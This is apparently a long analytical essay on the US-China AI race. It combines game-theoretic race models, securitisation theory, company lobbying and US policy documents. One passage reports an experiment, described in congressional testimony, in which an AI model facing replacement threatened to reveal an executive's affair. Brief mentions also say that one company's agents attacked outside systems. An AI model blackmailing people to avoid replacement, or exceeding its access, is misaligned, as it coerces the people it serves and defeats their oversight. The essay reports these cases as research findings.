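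*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how hostility between rivals affects the risk of an AI disaster. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

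A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1. Someone who rates authoritarian supremacy and loss of control as equally bad is assuming an enmity of 1.

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, its AI becomes one point more likely to cause a disaster. These effects balance when *s* × *e* is one half. At an enmity of 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, both choose complete safety.

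For *n* teams, the general result is *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Five teams with an enmity of 1 would cause a disaster 80% of the time. A higher µ makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when µ is 1:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
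|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team has more reason to gamble when it knows it is weak, and more reason to hurry when it sees a rival close behind.

The model is too simple to estimate real risks, because in it somebody always builds the AI and no team can stay out. But it does show why equating the catastrophes is dangerous, because the worse a rival's victory seems, the more risk of disaster a team will accept to prevent it. This leaves both teams worse off. At an enmity of 1 with no information, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both were completely safe.

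An enmity of 1 may still be justified. If a rival's victory really would be as bad as a disaster, each team is right to take the risk as long as the other does. Both teams need a way to stop together, which the model doesn't include.

### A game in which both sides can hold back

A simpler game adds that option. Two countries choose once, without seeing each other's choice, whether to race or hold back. The payoffs are invented:

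- If both hold back, each gets 5.
- A country that wins the race and keeps control of its AI gets 10.
- A country that loses to its rival gets −50.
- If anyone loses control of the AI, both get −100.

The chance of losing control is *p* if both countries race and *p*/2 if only one does, because a country with no rival close behind can be more careful. If control holds, a country that races alone wins, and if both race, each is equally likely to win.

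A country that races alone gets 10 with probability 1 − *p*/2 and −100 with probability *p*/2, which comes to 10 − 55*p*. The same method gives the other payoffs:

| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | −50 − 25*p* |
| Race | 10 − 55*p* | −20 − 80*p* |

If *p* is below about 9%, racing is better whatever the rival does. At 5%, for example, racing gives a country 7.25 instead of 5 if its rival holds back, and −24 instead of −51.25 if its rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get −24, although each would get 5 if both held back.

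Between about 9% and 55%, each country should do what the other does. At 20%, if the other country holds back, holding back gives 5 and racing gives −1. If the other country races, racing gives −36 and holding back gives −55. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Both countries want to hold back, and will do so if each is confident enough that the other will too.

Above 55%, a country is better off holding back, whether or not its rival does. This is what Tegmark calls a suicide race.

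Suppose that losing to the rival is as bad as losing control, so it also counts as −100. A country that holds back while its rival races then gets −100 whether or not the rival keeps control. If it races too, it gets −45 − 55*p*, which is better at any *p* below 100%, so no level of danger makes holding back alone the better choice. The difference is tiny when the race is almost certainly fatal. At 99%, racing gives −99.45 and holding back gives −100.

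The 9% threshold doesn't move, because it applies when the rival holds back, and a country can't lose to a rival that isn't racing. Above 9%, two countries that regard the catastrophes as equally bad can still both hold back, but each must trust the other more. If *p* is 20% and losing counts as −50, a country should hold back when it is at least 76% sure that its rival will. If losing counts as −100, it must be at least 88% sure. Two governments that were each 80% sure that the other would hold back would do so themselves in the first case and race in the second.

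Treating the two catastrophes as equally bad therefore supports racing against a rival who is already racing, but it supports starting a race only if the danger of losing control is small.

Even at the lower valuation, the case for holding back while a rival races depends on one racer being less dangerous than two. If the chance of losing control were *p* either way, a country that dropped out would give up its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so racing would again be the better response to a racing rival for any *p* below 1.

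### What the published models add

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma because of the assumptions people use to justify it. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. AI would then have to improve so quickly that no rival could keep up, which would leave very little time to work out how to control it, and an AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's. Someone who thinks losing the race would be disastrous therefore has reason to think *p* is high too.

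They admit that a government might build superintelligence anyway. In their example, the United States believes that building it carries a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival, and that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it builds, because 10% is less than 20%. This conclusion depends on rating the two outcomes as equally bad. If China also had a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, the United States should build only if it thought Chinese dominance was more than about 44% as bad as loss of control.

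Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who rejected the equal rating. Recalling the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, Compton said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, generalizes the point about the 9% threshold. If building nothing counts as zero and a lone racer always wins unless it loses control, the threshold depends only on how good winning is and how bad losing control is. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable once the probability of losing control passes 10%. The post responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the risk is well above 50%, because a country that secretly builds a working AGI has won before anyone can retaliate.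 In this model, 50% would be the right threshold for an agreement only if losing control were no worse than winning is good.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a different result for RAND. Two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one. The first to develop AGI gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, *c*, for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still has a chance, *x*, of coming first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

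(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and otherwise a coordination game, in which both countries can keep to the normal pace as long as each expects the other to. Suppose that *x* is 30%, *A* is 100 and *B* is 20. The left side is then 0.2 × 80, or 16, so any danger that costs more than 16 makes cooperation possible.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the country that loses the race still benefits from AGI, though less than the winner, so *B* is always positive. If losing meant living under a foreign dictatorship, *B* might be −100. The left side would then rise to 40, and the danger would have to be two and a half times as great before either country had a reason to hold back. In this model, unlike the payoff example, fear of losing can turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

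The difference comes from what happens when both countries hold back. In the payoff example, nobody builds AGI, so nobody loses. In RAND's model, the race continues at a normal pace, and each country still has a 50% chance of coming second. The pairing therefore supports racing more strongly if countries can agree only to slow down than if they can agree to stop. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both expect somebody to build powerful AI, so their position is closer to RAND's model. An agreement to slow down would also have to reassure each side about who finishes first.

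Repeated choices can help countries cooperate, according to Abraham and colleagues, because a country that cheats this year can expect its rival to retaliate next year. But the game ends once a country builds AGI, so its rival cannot retaliate afterward. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. If powerful AI arrives within a year or two, as Amodei expects, countries will have few rounds in which to build trust.

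A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), is more pessimistic. It starts from a single-round game in which both countries sabotage each other, even though mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Adding AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes growing existential risks, such as misalignment. In both RAND papers, fear of AI itself encourages cooperation more than fear of the rival does.

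In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that uncontrolled superintelligence would do a country more harm than winning the race could do it good. They set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers, and find four possible situations. Both countries pause if both fear catastrophe enough, and both race if neither does, most often when they are nearly level. Between these are a trust dilemma and what they call subversion, in which the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it.

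Amodei's proposal to slow down must above all avoid subversion, and he would do this by denying chips to the follower. Roussel and colleagues think mutual restraint is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear uncontrolled AI, and cite polls in which 64% of Americans say that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is proven safe. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Polls of citizens are also weak evidence of how a president, or Xi Jinping, weighs the payoffs.

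*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner's objection to all of these hopes. He thinks that leaders who understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that military predominance was at stake, so their fear of losing would grow along with their fear of the technology. He considers any arms-control agreement unstable because "breakout", a sudden dash for superintelligence, would be too easy. This is a problem for anyone who expects a frightening accident to bring the two governments together. But the objection depends on how quickly one side could detect cheating, so better inspections would weaken it.

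### How a belief in the race can create one

Between 9% and 55% in the payoff example, a country's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If American officials believe China is racing, they should race, and Chinese officials who see them racing should do the same. In this range, a false belief about the rival is enough to start a race, even if both countries would have preferred to hold back.

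RAND has observed how such beliefs affect advice. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of an exercise, Two Moonshots, in which participants had to advise the president on how to respond to two events. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support.

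Participants who believed AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or countering China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some advantage for what Predd and colleagues call "an entente with China". Amodei had used "entente" to mean a coalition against China's government.

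This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence about the essays. Participants' beliefs were not randomly assigned, so people who already distrusted China may have been more willing to believe in a first-mover advantage. Participants were also told that China was racing, which real officials have to find out for themselves. The exercise does suggest that the two halves of the pairing support opposite recommendations, and that people who accept both follow the one that frightens them more.

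Policymakers in Washington have focused mostly on the half of the pairing that concerns China. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They describe three dangers of racing: the rival may win, the competition may cause a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. If the United States races to keep China from winning, it increases the other two dangers.

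Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, similarly argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that there is little evidence of a Chinese bid for decisive superintelligence. He adds that American talk of a race could provoke one.

It is harder to establish whether the essays caused this. The commission made its recommendation five months after *Situational Awareness* and one month after *Machines of Loving Grace*, but American politicians had worried about Chinese technology for years and were already competitive. Aschenbrenner and Amodei added the idea that a few months' lead in one technology could decide everything, which makes compromise look far more dangerous than it would in an ordinary rivalry.

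### The companies that use the argument

Technology companies stand to benefit from fear of a Chinese threat. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that they have promoted the race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. He shares Altman's fear of autocracy but dismisses the fear of uncontrollable AI, which leaves a simple argument for developing AI faster.

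OpenAI did something similar in March 2025 in its suggestions for the White House's AI Action Plan. It asked for relief from the hundreds of AI bills under discussion in the states, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It argued that such laws would slow American companies down and be harder to enforce against Chinese ones.

OpenAI also wanted the government to protect its right to train models on copyrighted material. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies could not, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI over such training at the time, so a policy that helped the United States against China would also have helped the company in court.

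Some of this is reasonable, since fifty different sets of rules would be a burden and Chinese developers probably do give less attention to American copyright. But a requirement to pay authors wouldn't give China a decisive superintelligence lead, and a state law requiring safety tests may protect people from uncontrollable AI, the other catastrophe in Altman's 2023 sentence. In its submission, OpenAI replaced that second danger with bureaucracy when it promised to protect people's freedom to use AI from autocratic powers and from "layers of laws and bureaucracy".

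Anthropic has used the fear of China to ask for more government intervention. In its own submission that month, it called for tighter export controls and for government tests of whether models endanger national security. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposal to ban state AI laws for ten years, and in September the company endorsed a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans. The two companies have the same investors to please and fear the same rival, yet they drew nearly opposite conclusions about regulation, so the fear of autocracy can't by itself explain what either of them asked for.

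Critics reply that Anthropic's requests are also good for its business. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is sincere, but describes the September plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, and the plan would have made them adopt tests that Anthropic already ran. Karpf expects the company to revise the proposals if they ever hinder it.

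Karpf also asks who would pay the outside evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who worked beside its staff for a fifth of that would soon apply to join them, and evaluators paid the same would depend on the industry they were judging. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He would prefer existing regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission to enforce the law more aggressively.

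His concern about evaluators is well founded. His broader claim, that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, became harder to defend in November, when Amodei proposed compulsory audits and a government power to block risky training. A slower pace isn't clearly good for a leading company, because if every developer has to wait after building a stronger model, the leader keeps its place but earns less from it. More importantly, a proposal can benefit Anthropic and still reduce the danger, so its effect on Anthropic's profits doesn't show whether it is right.

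The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, extends the suspicion to everyone who warns of existential risk. It argues that such warnings make flawed products look all-powerful, feed the idea of an arms race and strengthen the companies they are supposed to restrain. When it wrote this in 2025, the institute could cite a survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI. Progress in 2026 has made the products look much less like empty marketing. But the observation about who benefits still holds, since the governments that took the warnings most seriously also became the companies' customers and protectors.

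### The case for naming the danger

Amodei, Altman and Aschenbrenner have a good answer to the charge that they created the race, which is that rivals may race whatever an American essayist writes. In 2017, more than five years before Altman's essay, China's government adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Roussel and colleagues note that in 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. AI brings money, medical advances and better weapons, and a government can want those without a theory of decisive advantage. Keeping quiet about authoritarian supremacy would not have stopped any of this, and might have left democracies unprepared.

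The evidence on China's intentions is also less comforting than it seems, because a state that is behind and short of chips may hold back only until it is able to race. The plan for 2030 and Wu's roadmap don't show that Beijing wants a decisive lead, but a cautious government also has to prepare for what a rival might do.

Naming a danger does not create it. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The warning was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had recently discovered nuclear fission and nobody outside Germany knew how far German research had got. It also helped start the American programme. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The programme continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left because it had lost its original purpose.

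This history supports both sides. Einstein was right to speak up, and the critics are right that a race can outlive its justification. Someone who warns of a rival's progress should say what evidence would change their mind. Aschenbrenner and Amodei describe at length what would happen if China won, but say much less about what would convince them that China isn't trying to win.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed more directly. In a collection with colleagues, she argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between states more stable by replacing guesswork with knowledge. That knowledge might prevent a war that starts because both sides overestimate their strength. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know where they stand in the race take more risks with safety, so the same knowledge could also make an accident more likely.

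The best evidence against the claim that the pairing leads to racing is Amodei's change of policy. In 2024 he wanted democracies to scale quickly. In September 2026 he was just as afraid of authoritarian AI, but he wanted them to slow down. In the payoff example, he still thought losing would be as bad, but he had raised his estimate of *p* because AI was improving faster and a swarm of agents had already misbehaved outside the laboratory.

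Amodei still won't slow down more than the democracies' lead allows. The example recommends the same to someone who thinks losing to an autocracy is as bad as losing control. That person should slow down together with a rival if its restraint can be verified, but not let it win. Tegmark would say this is too little if the danger is as great as Amodei now believes. But Tegmark is right about a country acting alone only if there is a high chance of losing control and that outcome is clearly worse than living under the rival.

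## How the essays mirror the security language of governments

Amodei insists that democracies must not let an autocracy get ahead in AI. American officials held much the same position before he published any of his essays, and they often express it in similar words. The essayists may have persuaded officials, officials may have persuaded the essayists, or both may have drawn the same conclusion from the same rivalry. Securitisation theory, from the study of international relations, helps to compare the essays with the officials' statements.

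### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security* (1998). They argue that an issue becomes a security issue when somebody presents it as a threat to survival and an audience agrees. Until the audience agrees, the speaker has only tried to make it one. An analyst of such a claim asks who is speaking, what they say is under threat, what exceptional measure they want, and who has to accept the claim. The thing under threat is often a state, but it can also be a religion, a way of life or the human species. A measure is exceptional if people would normally reject it, as they would detention without trial.

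A critic of Aschenbrenner, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, illustrates the idea with a coal-fired power plant. If its pollution killed ten people a year in a neighbouring country, nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant. But if a missile fired across the same border killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a serious option. Although the missile does less harm, people already regard missiles as a matter of security.

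The theory allows that such threats can be real, so Amodei could be securitising AI and also be right about the danger.

The political scientist Nathan Sears applied the theory to threats to humanity in his 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto. He studied ten cases, including atomic energy, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. In each, some people wanted to protect humanity with restraint and shared rules, while others wanted to protect their own nation by building military strength and staying ahead. Sears found that the great powers failed to deal with the common danger when the national view won.

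Atomic energy is his clearest example. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control it, but wanted to keep its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first. Both demands made sense as national security policy, and the result was an arms race. Governments cooperated more successfully on the ozone hole, agreeing in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible. None of them had to worry that a rival would use those chemicals to conquer it.

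That difference is also a reason to be cautious about Sears's conclusion. Governments may talk about national survival because they already distrust each other, in which case the distrust would explain both the language and the failure. In the middle of the Cold War, the superpowers also agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and to ban biological ones, so thinking in national terms does not rule out cooperation.

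### What each author wants to protect

Aschenbrenner gives the clearest example of securing a nation when he says that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He writes as a former insider who has seen where the technology is going. The country under threat is the United States, and the exceptional measure is a government-led project to build superintelligence. He has to convince national security officials, who would run the project, and AI researchers, who would have to join it.

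Altman's 2024 op-ed fits the scheme less well. He wants to protect democracy from authoritarian governments, and he addresses politicians and newspaper readers. But he proposes more data centers, better security at AI companies and clearer export rules, which are ordinary industrial policy that Congress could approve without believing that anyone's survival was at stake.

In a passage from *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Bauschard quotes, Amodei warns of "grave danger for the United States and the world" if China gets ahead in AI. He wants to keep advanced chips from China and to let democracies slow down only as far as their lead allows. He is addressing the US government and the other AI companies. Elsewhere in the essay, he presents uncontrolled AI as a threat and asks for another unusual measure, government help so that competitors can slow down together. He is therefore trying to secure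 both humanity and the United States, two aims that Sears thinks usually conflict.

The authors also describe different things as under threat in different texts. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI would test "who we are as a species" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Anthropic focused on political systems in its May 2026 policy paper, writing that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead". Its representatives talk about America when they speak to Congress. Altman moved from "the world" in 2023 to democracy in 2024, and by November 2026 to humanity's control of its future. Aschenbrenner mentions a duty to "all of humanity" in his conclusion, but only after "the free world".

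These changes largely reflect the audience, since a senator answers to American voters and the reader of a long online essay may live anywhere. They are not necessarily dishonest, because a worldwide dictatorship would end American independence, democracy and everybody else's freedom.

Whether humanity or the United States comes first matters when protecting one would expose the other. Suppose China offered a verifiable agreement for both countries to slow AI development, provided China could first catch up with the United States. Uncontrolled AI would be less likely to escape, but the United States would lose its lead. Someone mainly concerned with humanity might sign the agreement, while someone mainly concerned with the United States would probably refuse.

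Amodei's rule that democracies should slow down only by the length of their lead favours refusing any longer slowdown. Sears's work would predict this, because the national goal limits the human one. Amodei could answer that a permanent dictatorship would be a catastrophe for humanity too. That answer is good if a Chinese lead would end in world domination, but less convincing if the lead would last a few months and leave China's rivals able to defend themselves.

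Amodei also presents uncontrolled AI as a Chinese danger. He writes that projects associated with the Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". But earlier in the essay, he gives two reasons for slowing down, one of which is that an American company's agents attacked outside systems. He adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

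### The accusation that Aschenbrenner helped create the danger

The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that Aschenbrenner is making the world he describes more likely, because governments that come to believe superintelligence decides national survival will start the race he warns about. The critic compares Aschenbrenner to Edward Teller, the physicist who pushed for ever larger nuclear weapons and later promoted false claims about Soviet capabilities.

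The critic counts words as evidence. *Situational Awareness* contains "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger from AI itself. These counts show the essay's emphasis, but they understate Aschenbrenner's concern about misalignment. He devotes a chapter to controlling superintelligence, and he could explain why it might escape without using the word "humanity".

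A stronger objection concerns the "healthy lead" that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety. He would have the government get that lead by treating AI as a matter of survival, with the secrecy and urgency this brings. The same government would then have to relax enough to use the lead for safety. The critic doubts that it would, and cites the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles. The United States was in fact ahead, but the belief still helped to justify building more. A security agency that had been told for years that every month counted might similarly refuse to give up six months of its lead.

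The technological rivalry between the United States and China began before the 2024 essay, although the essay may have intensified it. China adopted its national AI plan in 2017, and the United States restricted sales to the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019. In October 2022, the Biden administration introduced broad controls on selling AI chips to China.

But people concerned with AI safety may have influenced the earlier policies too. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the chip controls partly to AI alignment circles, where researchers had proposed governing AI by restricting computing power. Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote an influential 2018 report that drew attention to the subject. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, was a major donor to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, and several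 of the center's former staff then worked on the controls in the Biden administration. According to The Cairo Review, what began as a way to stop anyone from misusing AI became, in 2021 and 2022, a way to hold back China.

If this account is right, the dates show that Aschenbrenner did not start the race, though the community he came from may have. The account shows that these people had access to power, but not that officials would have acted differently without them. A government that had already restricted Huawei had its own reasons to look for other technologies that China could not easily replace. The article's author also opposes the controls and has an interest in presenting them as the work of a small group.

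The same article cites Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". He still accepts that racing is dangerous, but has since decided that a Chinese lead would be dangerous too.

### Five official American texts

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. Its final report, published in March 2021, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade and called for the American military to be ready for AI by 2025. The report proposed staying at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, restricting exports of chip-making equipment, and forming a technology coalition with other democracies. Much of what Amodei later called the entente strategy was therefore official advice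 three and a half years before his essay. The commission did not argue that a lead of months in superintelligence could be decisive.

That idea is closer to the Manhattan Project-style programme for AGI that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress in November 2024. The recommendation, which contained no safety measures, called for multiyear contracts for AI and cloud companies and the Defense Department's highest priority rating for the project's supplies.

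In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the plan treats winning the AI race as an economic and national security imperative, and Trump writes in it that AI could "reshape the global balance of power". The plan is to tighten controls on chip-making equipment, explore ways to check where exported chips are, and sell complete packages of American AI to allies.

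The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), published in November, calls for American technology and standards, particularly in AI, to "drive the world forward", and counts AI among the technologies that will decide military power. It also offers possible benefits, such as technology sharing, to countries that take on more of their region's defence and align their export controls with America's. This resembles the bargain in Amodei's entente strategy, but does not require countries to reject AI-powered repression.

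The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 deals mainly with safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page pact, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the pact "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The same day, he ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

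The two commissions and the action plan share three ideas with Aschenbrenner and Amodei. They describe a contest with two sides, although many other countries use and develop AI. They present the time for action as short, because China might soon catch up or because AGI is near. And they treat computing power as essential to winning, with chips as the part that America and its allies can most easily keep from China. The National Security Strategy fits this pattern less closely, since it treats China mainly as an economic competitor and sets no deadline.

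The table compares these texts with the essays on three points where they differ.

| Text | Loss of control | Limits on the state at home | Democracy abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Spend part of a lead on safety | Rely on existing checks and balances | Alliance of democracies |
| Amodei, 2024–2026 | Slow down; let government block risky training | New laws on autonomous weapons and personal data | Coalition members must reject AI-powered repression |
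| Commission on AI, 2021 | Test reliability; leave nuclear launches to humans | Stronger privacy oversight | Coalition of democracies |
| US-China Commission's AGI proposal, 2024 | None | None | None |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Fund research on understanding and controlling AI | None on surveillance | Promote standards that reflect American values |
| National Security Strategy, 2025 | None | General warning against abuse of power | Do not impose democracy |
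| White House Accord, 2026 | Voluntary controls and outside evaluators | None, as it covers companies | Not a subject |

The official texts do touch on loss of control. In the action plan, the administration acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to use AI where lives are at stake. But it treats this as a research problem. The accord came after what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, yet it still leaves the companies to police themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility".

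In the terms of securitisation theory, Washington has accepted staying ahead of China as a matter of survival, but not keeping AI under control. It restricts trade and has considered a wartime-style programme to stay ahead, while relying on promises to control AI.

The administration and Amodei differ just as much over democracy. The National Security Strategy says the administration will not impose "democratic or other social change" on other countries, and it blames earlier leaders for believing that "permanent American domination of the entire world" was in America's interest. Amodei's "eternal 1991" was meant to be a coalition's victory rather than one country's, but it depended on the kind of lasting superiority and democratic mission that the strategy rejects. An administration can therefore agree with him about beating China without wanting the future he hopes that would bring.

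The strategy says the government must never abuse its "fearsome powers" at home, but it proposes no limits on AI surveillance. The 2021 commission was closer to Amodei on this point.

### Influence between Anthropic and Washington

Similar ideas do not prove influence, because two people can read the same news about China and independently come to fear it. Better evidence would be a borrowed phrase, an explicit citation, or a person who carried an idea between governments and the essayists. All three exist, though they prove less than critics of the AI industry sometimes suggest.

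In June 2025, Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, borrowed Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to explain powerful AI to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In his testimony, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, Clark (2025) told the committee, whose subject was competition with China rather than AI safety, that America must win the race, but that winning was "necessary but not sufficient" because developers also had to get safety right.

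Clark then used the danger of uncontrolled AI as another argument for an American victory. He described an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails suggesting that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs it threatened to reveal the affair. Clark added that models from every major AI company behaved similarly, but concluded that the United States could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China.

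His figures on biological weapons give that comparison some support. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused four of the 24 dangerous questions Anthropic asked it, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. The American models were clearly safer, but they still answered about half of the questions, which is a reason to doubt that an American victory would solve the problem.

Clark's colleague Tarun Chhabra gave much less space to safety when he addressed senators that December. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) wrote that China's leaders wanted "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies. He mentioned misaligned behaviour only briefly, mostly as something Chinese companies fail to report on. He said that the contest was between systems of government and "not peoples". But he also wanted to "maintain and extend American dominance in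 AI", so he moved from defending democracy to defending the power of one country.

Chhabra also carried ideas in the other direction. Before he joined Anthropic, he worked on technology and national security at the Biden White House, which introduced the chip controls of 2022. Eric Schmidt served on the 2021 commission and later co-wrote two of the strategies discussed earlier. Jason Matheny, whom Amodei thanks for comments on his June 2026 essay, was also a member of the commission. The same small group of people advises governments, runs research institutes and works for AI companies, so it is often impossible to tell where an idea began.

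Access to officials did not always change policy. Chhabra asked the administration not to let China buy chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. Six days later, Trump announced that he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. In January, Amodei compared selling such chips to China to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons, and eWeek's *Anthropic CEO* used the comparison in its headline. A year earlier, he had written in his essay on DeepSeek, in a passage quoted by ChinaTalk, that the company's releases made export controls "even more existentially important". Amodei's language was strongly securitising, but Trump, whose agreement mattered most, treated the chips as something to trade.

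Amodei explicitly cites US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In June 2026, Bessent described China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that he said on 8 September that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter" and there would be "no day after tomorrow". Within days, Amodei published the passage about grave danger, which begins "I agree with Secretary Bessent".

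Bessent and Amodei drew different conclusions from this shared fear. At the same event, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. In his essay, Amodei argued for slowing down. He may have cited Bessent to convince a sceptical administration that a slower pace would not mean surrender. But he also endorsed the premise officials use to reject any slowdown, and they can quote him on China while ignoring the rest of the essay.

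By citing Bessent, Amodei chose to present his own view as agreement with the government. He had warned about a Chinese lead since 2024, so the citation does not show that Bessent persuaded him.

### China's answer

In October 2023, before most of the essays appeared, President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for all countries that sets out China's official position. In it, China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. It also opposes using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply chain, plainly a reference to American chip controls. China wants developing countries to have a larger voice and discussions to take place through the United Nations.

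The initiative predates the entente strategy but reads almost like a reply to it. China also rejects using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs and social systems, which would rule out Amodei's plan to give dissidents AI that their governments cannot block.

Beijing reacted similarly to Amodei's September 2026 plan, calling it a Cold War script. Opinion outside the government was less hostile. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that Chinese technology and policy experts, much like their American counterparts, were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it. This suggests that Amodei's safety proposals might find an audience in China if he separated them from the demand that China remain permanently at a disadvantage.

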